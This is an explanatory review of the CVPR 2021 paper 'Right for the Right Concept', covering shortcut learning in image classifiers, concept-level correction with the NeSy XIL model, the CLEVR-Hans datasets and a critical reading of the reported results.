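# “Right for the Right Concept” by Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, and the correction of image classifiers through their concepts

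## Why a heat map may not be enough to correct a classifier

In *Right for the Right Concept* (CVPR 2021), Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed a way to correct image classifiers that give right answers for bad reasons. Researchers could already let a person inspect a heat map of what mattered to a prediction, mark the wrong regions and retrain the classifier on that feedback. Stammer and colleagues addressed cases where the region is right but the reason is still wrong, as when a classifier picks out the correct object but relies on its color. Their classifier gives explanations that name objects and attributes, so a person can correct it with an instruction such as "never focus on the color".

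### Clever-Hans behavior and confounders

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in front of German audiences in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary body language in the people around it. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that get correct answers from a cue unrelated to the task.

Such a cue is a confounder, a feature that goes with the correct label in the training data although the task does not depend on it. For example, some of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, carry a source tag in the lower left corner. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network on five of the collection's classes, and it relied on the tag to recognize horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen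 and colleagues (2019) had already exposed this kind of behavior in popular vision models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Schramowski and colleagues point out that Lapuschkin and colleagues advised caution but offered no way to repair the models.

Stammer and colleagues use "confounder" loosely to mean a misleading cue, as is common in machine learning. In statistics, the word refers more strictly to a common cause that makes two other things correlate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey also from Darmstadt, recommends keeping the word for the statistical meaning and calling the misleading cue a shortcut.

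Accuracy figures do not normally reveal a confounder, because the cue also works on test images that come from the same source as the training images. The usual next step is a heat map, which shows which regions of an image mattered to a prediction. Stammer and colleagues compute theirs with the method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a given class responds to changes in each feature map and averages that response into one weight per map. It then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero. The result, stretched to the size of the image, is a coarse map with one number for each location. If the network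 separates color from shape at all, it does so in different feature maps, and adding the maps together merges them.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Explanatory interactive learning, or XIL, lets a person correct a model through its explanations. The model predicts a label for an image, a procedure such as Grad-CAM computes an explanation of the prediction, and a person looks at both. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The model then trains again on the labels and marks, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call the steps select, explain, obtain and revise, where "select" means choosing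 which images to show the person.

XIL is designed for cases where a model predicts the right label but gives a wrong explanation. Ordinary active learning, in which the model selects examples it classifies with low confidence for a person to label, does nothing in these cases because the label needs no correction.

The retraining step is the oldest part. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, whose title the 2021 paper echoes, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had annotators mark parts of an input as irrelevant. They then added a training penalty that grows with the prediction's sensitivity to those parts. One of their tests was Decoy MNIST, which adds a small gray square to a random corner of each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training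 images and 55% on the test images, and penalizing sensitivity to the squares overcame the problem.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) added a person to the learning process and named the approach explanatory interactive learning. When the person marks a component of an example as irrelevant, their procedure makes copies of the example with that component randomized or otherwise changed and the label kept the same. These counterexamples teach the model not to depend on the component. The procedure works for any kind of classifier and doesn't change the training objective.

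Schramowski and colleagues then applied XIL to a scientific problem in a 2020 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They trained a network to distinguish healthy discs of sugar beet leaf from discs inoculated with a fungus, using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than red, green and blue. It reached 99% accuracy, which was suspiciously high for a hard task. Grad-CAM maps showed that for inoculated samples the network was relying on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist ruled out the background as a valid reason for the classification, and retraining with a penalty for using it gave 95% accuracy on the original data. The team had no test images free of the confounder, so they overwrote the background with average values from the whole image. The uncorrected network then fell to 50%, which is chance level, while the corrected one scored 82%. The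 size of the gain depended on how the background was overwritten. When the averages came from the background alone, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

### The Color-MNIST example

Agar, corner squares and source tags each occupy their own part of the image, so a person can draw a line around them. Stammer and colleagues call such confounders spatially separable. In their overview of earlier confounded datasets, all except Color-MNIST are of this kind, including a skin cancer collection in which about half the benign images show a colored patch.

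In Color-MNIST, each digit class is drawn in its own color in the training set, and the pairing changes in the test set. Stammer and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers, which scored 100% on the training set and 23% on the test set. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned something about shape, but it relied mostly on color.

Stammer and colleagues then looked at a single mistake, a zero that the network classified as a nine. The zero had the color that all nines had in training. The Grad-CAM map for this prediction highlights the digit, as a person would want. Someone who saw only the map would find nothing to correct, and would have to know how the training colors were distributed to understand the error. They call the model "wrong for the right reason", although only the highlighted location is right.

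"Right for the Right Concept" opens with an example that has the same structure but a more complex scene. Images of the target class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training images the large cube is always gray. A heat map that highlights the cube is equally consistent with a network that has learned "large cube" and one that has learned "gray cube".

### The argument, step by step

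The case for moving beyond heat maps rests on four claims, and they are not equally secure.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but generally not which property of that part mattered. Grad-CAM on an ordinary image cannot show the property because it gives each location only one number. The explanations that Ross and colleagues use are more detailed, with a separate value for each color channel of each pixel, and the hyperspectral maps in the plant study showed which wavelengths mattered as well as which regions. But separate channel values don't always distinguish color from shape. If a digit is pure red on black, the red channel contains both the shape of its strokes and their color, so a high value there could mean either. Even the location is not always reliable. Friedrich and colleagues compared six XIL methods on separable confounders only and found that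 different kinds of heat map sometimes contradicted one another. On Decoy MNIST, a Grad-CAM map of an uncorrected network highlighted nothing at the corner square, although the network's accuracy showed that it was using the square.

When the confounder and the true feature share the same pixels, no mask separates them. To mark the digit as irrelevant is to forbid its shape too, and to leave it unmarked is to permit its color. The best evidence for this claim comes from Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, who tried several explanation penalties on both kinds of confounder. In their version of Color-MNIST the test colors are inverted. These are the test accuracies:

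| Training method | Decoy MNIST (separable) | Color-MNIST (inseparable) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients, another penalty on attributions | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 97.2% | 31.0% |

All three penalties stop the classifier from relying on the corner squares, but none comes close to stopping it from relying on the colors. The 10% score for expected gradients is what a network gets by giving the same answer for every image.

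Stammer and colleagues consider several ways around the difficulty. Rieger and colleagues reached 31% by penalizing the contribution of pixels in isolation, since a single pixel can convey color but not shape. Stammer and colleagues reply that this penalty suits one particular task, has no connection to the model's explanations, and achieves little, which seems fair. They also consider penalizing the color channels directly and adding counterexamples with the colors changed. They call both non-trivial and inconvenient, but don't claim that either is impossible. This objection is weak for Color-MNIST, because recoloring digits is easy for anyone who can already make the dataset and, as Rieger and colleagues remark, reducing the images to one color channel would solve the task outright. The objection is stronger for scenes with many objects, where someone would have to repaint one cube in each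 of thousands of images, and where color may be irrelevant to one class and decisive for another.

The most serious alternative is debiasing with a known bias. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict a digit's color from the features that a second network extracts, while training the second to recognize digits and make the first one fail. On colored digits, the result performed about as well as a network that had only handled grayscale images. An inseparable confounder can therefore be overcome without any attribute-level explanation. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge the method with the condition "if the bias is known", and their case depends on that condition. Someone has to suspect color beforehand, which a heat map on the digit gives no reason to do, and must also have color labels or a way to compute them.

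The third claim, which follows from this, is that a person has to state the correction in terms of attributes, for example that the cube's size and shape matter but its color does not. The work of Kim and colleagues in fact supports this claim, since they train their networks to unlearn an attribute. Correcting by attribute also saves labor, because a mask applies to only one image, while the rule "gray never matters" applies to every image.

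The last claim is that the model therefore needs explicit internal attributes that people can see in an explanation and correct. Stammer and colleagues provide these attributes with a neuro-symbolic model, in which a neural network turns the image into a table of objects and their properties and a second part predicts the class from the table. The claim that such attributes are necessary is too strong, because Kim and colleagues removed a color bias from a network that has no such table. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also describes work by Dreyer and colleagues that penalizes concepts without a predefined list of attributes. It uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts. An explicit table is convenient because a person can read the wrong reason off the explanation and correct it in the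 same terms, without having to guess it first.

### What the authors claim as new

The paper lists five contributions. Stammer and colleagues show that neuro-symbolic models are also prone to Clever-Hans behavior. To show this, they create CLEVR-Hans, a collection of rendered scenes with planted confounders. They build a new neuro-symbolic model from two existing components, slot attention and the set transformer, and provide a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) for revising the model's behavior. They also show that annotations of wrong explanations can correct the model efficiently, even when one annotation covers many images.

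As its fifth contribution, “Right for the Right Concept” presents its method, NeSy XIL, as the first neuro-symbolic form of XIL and the "first XIL approach that works on both the visual and the conceptual level". The loss has a term for each level, both adapted from earlier penalties on heat maps. In the experiments with the neuro-symbolic model, however, Stammer et al. assumed that its visual explanations were nearly perfect and corrected only the conceptual ones.

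## How the model explains itself and takes corrections

The concept module produces the classifier's table of objects and attributes, and the reasoning module predicts the class from that table. Each module has its own kind of explanation and is designed to take its own kind of correction. For example, a training image with a large gray cube and a large cylinder might also show a small yellow sphere beside them.

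### From image to table

A convolutional network first turns the image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The grid does not yet separate the cube from the cylinder, so slot attention groups the features by object. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced slot attention in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* as a component that takes the output of such a network and produces a set of vectors, called slots, each of which can represent one object. Stammer and colleagues use ten slots, enough for the scenes with the most objects.

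The slots start out as random vectors. At each location in the grid, the module calculates how well the features there match each slot, then converts the ten results into shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The module then updates each slot with an average of the features across the grid, weighted by that slot's shares. A slot that has taken in features from part of the cube matches the rest of the cube better, so its shares there grow in the next round. Stammer and colleagues run three rounds.

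In symbols, the shares are

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}_{\text{slots}}\left(\frac{k(F)\,q(S)^{T}}{\sqrt{D'}}\right)$$

where F holds the grid of features and S the slots. The learned maps k and q bring both to the same length, D′, so that multiplying them gives a matching score. Softmax is the function that turns the scores into shares. B has a row for each location and a column for each slot, and a slot's column, laid out as a picture, is its attention map.

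A small network then converts each slot into a row of the table. CLEVR-Hans builds on CLEVR, an older collection of rendered scenes whose objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colors. Each shape, size, material and color has its own entry in the row, and three more entries give the position. For the cube in the example, the entries for "large", "cube" and "gray" should be close to 1 and those for the other sizes, shapes and colors close to 0.

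Earlier neuro-symbolic models by Yi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues got their tables from Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, and processed the objects one at a time. Stammer and colleagues prefer slot attention because it handles the whole scene at once and its attention maps can be used directly to trace a row of the table back to the image.

### From table to class

Slots are interchangeable, so the cube may occupy the fourth row in one image and the ninth in the next. An ordinary network that processes the table's rows in order would have to relearn the class rule for every arrangement. The reasoning module is therefore a set transformer, a network by Lee and colleagues whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs.

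The part of the model that predicts the class begins with two layers of self-attention. For each row, a layer uses the contents of the rows to calculate a weight for every row, then mixes in information from them according to those weights. The row for the large cube can then also record that the scene contains a large cylinder, which matters because neither object determines the class alone. A pooling step combines the rows into a single vector, again with weights that depend on their contents, and a final layer turns this vector into a score for each class. The order of the rows doesn't affect the scores, because the weights depend on what the rows contain and not on their position, and a weighted sum is the same in any order.

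Although the model is neuro-symbolic, its reasoning module is a neural network, a set transformer, and contains no written rules. A person can read the table but can't see how the network uses it, so the reasons for a prediction have to be estimated. Stammer and colleagues note that decision trees or logic circuits could in principle replace the set transformer, provided they can handle unordered sets. The rules that produced a prediction could then serve as its explanation.

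### Tracing a prediction back to attributes

For the estimate, Stammer and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. It starts from a baseline, here a table filled with zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual table, so that all entries grow together. Along the way it measures how steeply the class score g responds to each entry. The importance of entry j is

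$$IG_j(z) = (z_j - \tilde z_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(\tilde z + \alpha (z - \tilde z)\big)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

where z is the actual table and z̃ the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this is the value of the entry times the average slope.

The average matters because the slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose a class score depends only on the gray entry, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the entry goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the entry's actual value of 1, the slope is zero, as though gray were irrelevant. The average slope over the whole path is 1, which gives gray an Integrated Gradients score of 1.

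Stammer and colleagues then keep only the positive scores, so an attribute that counts against the class gets a zero. The published formula has a misprint at this point. It takes the minimum of each score and zero, which would discard the positive scores and keep the negative ones. The sentence that introduces it describes the opposite, and the technical appendix places the explanation scores between 0 and 1, where negative values cannot occur. The formula also adds up the scores of all attributes, which would leave one number per image, although the loss needs one for every entry. The version that fits the rest of the paper is

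$$\hat e^{\,g}_j = \max\big(IG_j(z),\,0\big)$$

Because the baseline is zero, the formula multiplies by the entry, and an entry of 0 always gets a score of 0. The explanation can therefore include only attributes that an object has, a consequence the paper does not discuss. If the network fails to recognize a scene because its large cube is blue instead of gray, the explanation of that mistake does not include the missing gray. A person would have to find the confounder in images where the cube is gray.

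The heat map comes last. If any attribute in a slot's row scores at or above a threshold t, the model adds that slot's attention map to the picture, and it leaves out all the other slots:

$$\hat e^{\,h} = \sum_{k} B_k \quad \text{over the slots } k \text{ with } \max_j \hat e^{\,g}_{kj} \ge t$$

A person can also choose the slots by hand. Like the Grad-CAM maps, this heat map shows only a location, but the table that comes with it gives a reason. In a scene with three cubes, the heat map shows which cube a row of the table describes.

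### Turning a correction into a table

A correction must have the same form as the explanation so that a loss can compare the two. Visual feedback is a mask over the image, as in earlier work on XIL. Feedback on concepts is a binary table with the same rows and columns as the table of objects.

The person doesn't have to fill it in by hand. Stammer and colleagues let feedback take the form of logical rules, such as the rule that every image of class 1 contains a large cube:

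$$\text{class}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, o \in x:\ \text{large}(o) \wedge \text{cube}(o)$$

For each image of class 1, the procedure searches the table for the object the rule describes and puts a 1 under "large" and a 1 under "cube" in that object's row. The row differs from image to image, but the person states the rule only once. If the concept module has misclassified the cube as a cylinder, no row matches the rule, so the procedure cannot apply the correction to that image.

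A rule can apply to one image, to all images of a class or to the whole dataset. "In this picture the sphere is irrelevant" is a correction of one image, the large-cube rule covers a class, and "gray never matters" is a global rule. The final table for an image combines all the rules that apply to it:

$$A^s = A^{\text{sample}} \vee A^{\text{class}} \vee A^{\text{all}}$$

An entry is 1 if at least one rule marks it.

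### The loss and its two forms

The model trains on the sum of its ordinary classification loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability, and a penalty for each kind of explanation:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_v \sum_i r\big(A^v_i, \hat e^{\,h}_i\big) + \lambda_s \sum_i r\big(A^s_i, \hat e^{\,g}_i\big)$$

The sums run over the training images. The first penalty compares the heat map with the person's mask, the second compares the attribute scores with the feedback table, and the λs set the weight of each. This is the form in the December 2020 preprint. The published paper replaces the two weights with λ and 1 − λ, but its appendix reports weights of 10, 20 and 1,000, which make sense only if the two weights are set separately.

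The function r measures disagreement, and it has two forms. When the person marks what should matter, r is the squared difference between feedback and score, added up over all entries. Here is an invented example with three entries from the row of the gray cube:

| Attribute | Feedback | Score before | Squared error | Score after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
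| Cube | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Gray | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 2.26 | | 0.06 |

Before the correction, the network relies on the color gray and almost ignores size and shape. Training lowers the total loss by shifting importance from color to size and shape.

The zeros in the feedback matter as much as the ones, because the network is trained to ignore anything the person leaves unmarked. Someone who marked the cube but forgot the cylinder would teach it only half the rule, so this form of feedback requires a person who knows the complete rule.

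Integrated Gradients computes explanations from gradients, so the training procedure has to differentiate those gradients again to reduce the squared error. Stammer and colleagues changed one line of Captum, a library of explanation methods, so that it keeps the information needed for this second differentiation.

When the person marks what should not matter, r is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which Stammer and colleagues apply to the table instead of to pixels:

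$$\sum_{d} \left( A_{d}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \hat z_{d}} \sum_{k} \log \hat y_{k} \right)^2$$

Here ẑ is the table that the concept module produces, d runs over its entries, and ŷ holds the predicted probabilities of the classes k. The penalty is large if a small change in a marked entry would noticeably change the sum of the log probabilities. Entries with a 0 don't count toward the penalty, so the person only has to know that gray is wrong and doesn't have to state the rest of the rule. But the penalty doesn't specify what the network should use instead of gray, so the network may turn to size and shape, or to another confounder that nobody has marked.

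A 1 therefore means "use this" in the squared error and "don't use this" in the gradient penalty, so one table could not hold both kinds of feedback. The experiments keep them separate, using the squared error for complete class rules and the gradient penalty for the global rule about gray.

The gradient penalty is also less closely tied to the explanation than one would expect from the general loss. The person sees Integrated Gradients scores, but the penalty uses only the slope at the actual table. In the earlier example of a class score that levels off, the explanation would give gray a full score of 1, while the penalty for that image would be zero. Stammer and colleagues object that the penalty of Rieger and colleagues has no connection to the explanations, and a milder form of this objection applies to the gradient penalty.

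### What the experiments actually used

Stammer and colleagues describe the model as end-to-end differentiable, meaning that a classification error could adjust every part of it, including how the concept module recognizes colors. However, they did not train the model end to end.

Stammer and colleagues first trained the concept module separately for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data, on the original CLEVR images, with the correct attributes of every object as labels. Computer-generated scenes come with such labels, but someone would have to write them for photographs. CLEVR-Hans comes from the same scene generator, so the module had already been trained on the same kinds of objects. The module had also learned colors from images without the planted link between gray and large cubes.

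They then replaced the module's graded outputs for shape, size and color with hard choices. If the module gave gray 0.7 and blue 0.3, the table recorded gray as 1 and blue as 0. They say they did this for simplicity. The step also prevents end-to-end training through these three attributes, because a small change in the module's output usually leaves a hard choice unchanged and so produces no gradient. Classification errors therefore could not affect how the module recognized them.

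Only the reasoning module, a small network that received a nearly perfect table, remained to be corrected. This is a sensible way to test in isolation whether feedback on concepts can remove a confounder. Stammer and colleagues applied visual corrections only to the ordinary convolutional network they used for comparison.

The weight on the conceptual penalty was 1,000 for CLEVR-Hans3, which has three classes, and 10 for CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven. With the printed formula and a weight of 1,000, the squared error of 2.26 in the invented example would add 2,260 to the loss for that image. A network that assigns equal probability to three classes has a classification loss of about 1.1. On CLEVR-Hans3, therefore, the network was learning mainly to match the prescribed explanations, at least early in training. The learning rate also started at 0.001 in the runs with explanation feedback and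 at 0.0001 in the runs without, so the feedback was not the only difference between them.

Stammer and colleagues simulated the user who gave the corrections instead of involving a person. This simulated user had full knowledge of the task and supplied the true class rules or, in the separate test of the global rule, the instruction to ignore gray. They trained with and without this feedback as two separate settings. The experiments therefore tested whether the loss can use correct feedback, but not whether a person looking at the explanations would have found the confounder and phrased the correction.

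## The CLEVR-Hans datasets and what the experiments showed

To test whether feedback has stopped a classifier from relying on a confounder, researchers need images in which the confounder isn't correlated with the label. Schramowski and colleagues had no such images of their sugar beet leaves. Stammer and colleagues rendered their scenes by computer, so they could build a confounder into the training images and randomize it in the test images.

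### The class rules and their confounders

CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven, including the same three. A rule about the objects in the scene defines each class:

| Class in CLEVR-Hans7 | Class in CLEVR-Hans3 | Rule | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is gray |
| 2 | 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is metal |
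| 3 | – | Two red objects with a cyan one in front of them | The cyan one is always a small cube |
| 4 | – | At least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one | None |
| 5 | – | Three spheres in the left half of the image | Possibly an overlap with class 6 |
| 6 | – | Three metal cylinders in the right half of the image | Possibly an overlap with class 5 |
| 7 | 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

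Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. Every training and validation image of a confounded class contains the confounder. In the test images, the large cube of class 1 has a random color, the small sphere of class 2 can be rubber or metal, and the cyan object of class 3 can have any shape and size.

Scenes contain three to ten objects, so every image in CLEVR-Hans3 shows at least one object that is not part of its class rule. Images of other classes can contain a large gray cube, but never together with a large cylinder. Gray is therefore a strong but imperfect cue for class 1.

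The entries for classes 5 and 6 are uncertain. In 10% of class 5 images, the right half also contains three metal cylinders, which satisfies the whole rule for class 6. Stammer and colleagues count four of the seven classes as confounded but describe a cue that changes in the test images for only three. The fourth is presumably class 5 or class 6. The overlap between the two classes is equally common in the training, validation and test images, so comparing validation and test accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on it.

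### Measuring Clever-Hans behavior by the gap

For the other confounders, the main measure is the comparison between validation and test accuracy. A model that relies on a confounder does well on the validation images but fails on test images that lack it. Stammer and colleagues therefore take high validation accuracy combined with low test accuracy as a sign of Clever-Hans behavior.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a classifier accepts an image as class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 only if the large cube is gray, and makes no other mistakes. Its validation accuracy would be 100%. If the large cubes in the test images take each of CLEVR's eight colors equally often, it would recognize only 12.5% of the class 1 test images. With 100% on the other two classes, its average test accuracy would be 70.8%.

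A small gap is not proof of good reasons, since a model that does badly on the validation images has little accuracy to lose.

### The 2021 accuracies

Stammer and colleagues trained every model from five random starting points. From each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation images, which contain the confounder, so the clean images had no influence on the choice. The comparison network is a convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet34 without its last six convolutional layers, which they removed because the full network's heat maps were too coarse. These are the average accuracies:

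| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 clean test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| CNN with corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, no feedback | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| NeSy XIL | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the CNN scored 70.3%, almost exactly what the gray-cube classifier would score. It recognized 12% of the class 1 test images, 97% of class 2 and all of class 3, which also fits that classifier. The network had apparently learned to require a gray cube for class 1, while the metal sphere in class 2 had little effect.

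The neuro-symbolic model without feedback also has a large gap, about 17 points on CLEVR-Hans3. This supports the claim that an explicit table of objects and attributes doesn't protect a model from confounders. The reasoning module received "gray" and "cube" as separate entries and still relied on gray.

NeSy XIL is 21 points better than the plain CNN on CLEVR-Hans3, but less than half of that gain comes from the feedback. Changing the architecture added 11.4 points, and the feedback added another 9.6. On CLEVR-Hans7, the gains were 6.5 and 4.0 points. The change of architecture also brought extra supervision, because the concept module had learned from attribute labels, while the CNN had only class labels.

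Stammer and colleagues suggest that the architecture helps because relevant features, such as an object's material, are more evident to the reasoning module. Material is an odd example, since the CNN already did well on the class with the material confounder. The improvement came from class 1, where the neuro-symbolic model averaged 53.0% without feedback.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting also trained the reasoning module on perfect tables, taken from the scene generator instead of the concept module. They describe its test accuracy with feedback as near-perfect but give no figure. This suggests that mistakes by the concept module cause most of NeSy XIL's remaining errors. However, the same concept module supplied the tables for the validation images, on which NeSy XIL scored 100%. Its mistakes must therefore lower accuracy mainly when the confounder is absent, perhaps because a gray cube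 compensates for a misread attribute elsewhere in the scene.

### Where correcting heat maps did help

Stammer and colleagues corrected the CNN's heat maps using masks that outlined the objects in each class rule. On CLEVR-Hans3, the new heat maps showed the relevant objects clearly, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points and stayed at 12% for class 1. We would expect this from the argument against heat maps, since a mask around the cube cannot exclude its color.

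On CLEVR-Hans7, the same correction raised accuracy by 4.8 points, more than the 4.0 that NeSy XIL gained over its own baseline. Nearly all of the improvement came from class 1, where the confounder was the same gray cube and the share of recognized images rose from 43% to 73%. The neuro-symbolic model started with fewer errors, and its feedback removed 44% of them, compared with 31% for the heat maps. Even so, the heading "Visual XIL fails on CLEVR-Hans" is accurate for only one of the two datasets.

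Stammer and colleagues don't discuss this gain, but they explain why class 1 is easier for every model in CLEVR-Hans7. With more classes, more images contain a large gray cube without a large cylinder, so gray predicts class 1 less well. This may also explain why the masks worked. If gray is already a weak cue, a network that has to attend to both the cube and the cylinder needs the color less. If so, heat maps can reduce reliance on an inseparable confounder by directing the network to other evidence, even though they cannot prevent it from using the confounder.

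### Whether the explanations improved

A model's accuracy can rise without its reasons improving, so Stammer and colleagues also compared the model's explanations with the true class rules. For each test image, they added up the absolute differences between the attribute scores and a table with a 1 for every attribute in the rule and a 0 elsewhere. Feedback reduced the average error from 4.99 to 1.37 (73%) on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 7.26 to 3.35 (54%) on CLEVR-Hans7.

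For class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, the error fell from 6.57 to 2.37. Four attributes are relevant to the class rule, "large" and "cube" for one object and "large" and "cylinder" for the other. The error on these four fell from 2.97 to 1.26. The rest of the error, which comes from importance the model gave to irrelevant attributes, fell from 3.60 to 1.11. The corrected model therefore relied more on the relevant attributes and less on the irrelevant ones, as intended.

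This result is limited evidence because the training loss penalized nearly the same quantity, using squared instead of absolute differences. It shows that the correction carried over to new images without the confounder, but it doesn't independently confirm that the scores reflect how the reasoning module decides.

Error fell least for classes 3 and 5 of CLEVR-Hans7, by 29% each. Both rules involve counting, two red objects in one and three spheres in the other, and Stammer and colleagues suspect that the set transformer counts poorly. Counting alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because error fell by 62% for class 6, which requires three metal cylinders, and by 73% for class 4, which requires at least five small objects. Class 3 may also have improved less because its rule depends on one object being in front of others, and a table of marked attributes has no entry for a relation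 between objects.

Accuracy on class 3 nevertheless rose from 78% to 92%, one of the largest gains in the dataset. These class figures are only a rough guide, because the published breakdowns do not always match the averages over five runs. For example, the uncorrected neuro-symbolic model's accuracy on class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 is 72% in the breakdown but 53.0% on average.

### The global rule "gray never matters"

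In the experiments so far, the simulated user supplied the complete class rules. Someone who knows those rules could simply program them and would hardly need a trained reasoning module. A more realistic test is the global rule, in which the user knows only that gray is irrelevant. Stammer and colleagues applied it to every image in CLEVR-Hans3 through the gradient penalty, with these results on the clean test images:

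| | Class 1 | All classes | Classes 2 and 3, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 53.0% | 81.7% | 96.1% |
| "Gray never matters" | 83.6% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

They describe the advantages as substantial for class 1 and minor for all classes together. The last column is not in their paper but follows from the other two. The three classes are equally large, so the overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Without feedback, classes 2 and 3 must have averaged

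$$\frac{3 \times 81.71 - 52.98}{2} \approx 96.1$$

and with the global rule

$$\frac{3 \times 83.26 - 83.59}{2} \approx 83.1$$

The rule therefore raised accuracy on class 1 by about 31 points and lowered it on the other classes by an average of about 13 points each. If accuracy on those classes had not changed, overall accuracy would have been 91.9%, slightly higher than with the complete class rules.

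A correct instruction to ignore gray should not have caused this loss, because none of the three class rules involves gray. Stammer and colleagues do not discuss the loss. Without its main cue for class 1, the network may have started to accept any large cube, including those in images of other classes. If so, this is a known weakness of feedback that rules out a wrong reason without supplying the right one.

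The rule also has a loophole, because each color has its own entry in the table. A network that does not use the entry for gray can still identify a gray object by the zeros in the other seven color entries, which the penalty does not cover.

Overall accuracy with the global rule also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, four times the reported improvement of 1.6. The gain on class 1 is much larger than the variation, so it is probably real. The experiment supports the claim that one short instruction can weaken a confounder in thousands of images, but not the claim that it produces a better classifier.

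### Later scores on the datasets

Other researchers have since used CLEVR-Hans to test their classifiers, but many of their scores are not comparable. Some train on a version without confounders. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), for example, distinguishes the original CLEVR-Hans3 from a non-confounded version in which training, validation and test images all follow the same distribution. A high score on the non-confounded version shows that a model can learn the class rules, but it does not show whether the model is prone to Clever-Hans behavior.

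Even ordinary networks get very different scores on CLEVR-Hans3:

| Source | Network | Training images | Confounded validation | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues, 2021 | Shortened ResNet34 | Confounded | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet18 | Confounded | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| de Olim Gaul and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet18 | Confounded | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| Turan and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet18 | Clean | – | 97.9% |

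The last row shows that a standard network learns the task easily once the confounder is gone. The third row comes from de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, concludes that some form of symbolic reasoning appears necessary for good performance unless models become much larger. But their ResNet18 scored only 59.0% on validation images that resemble its training images, so it had not learned even the confounded task well.

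De Olim Gaul and colleagues' own classifier uses representative training images as cases for a class. A case can defeat a less specific case with a different label, and cases that don't fit the new image are excluded. The classifier scored 75.6% on the confounded validation images and 75.1% on the clean test images. They take the small gap as a sign of more general rules, but accuracy is low on both sets. They also reran the 2021 neuro-symbolic model without feedback and got 82.4%, close to the original 81.7%. This confirms the baseline but doesn't test the effect of feedback.

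In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025), Teoh, Glocker and colleagues let two agents take turns choosing objects as evidence until they agree on a class. Depending on the configuration, the system scored between 78.5% and 82.0% on confounded images and between 52.6% and 55.3% on clean ones. They attribute the drop to slots that mix size, color and shape. But their simpler classifier, which also works directly from slots, scored 88.8% on clean images, with no gap between confounded and clean. De Olim Gaul and colleagues got 53.0% with a similar combination of slot attention and a small network. Differences of this size between similar baselines make rankings across papers unreliable.

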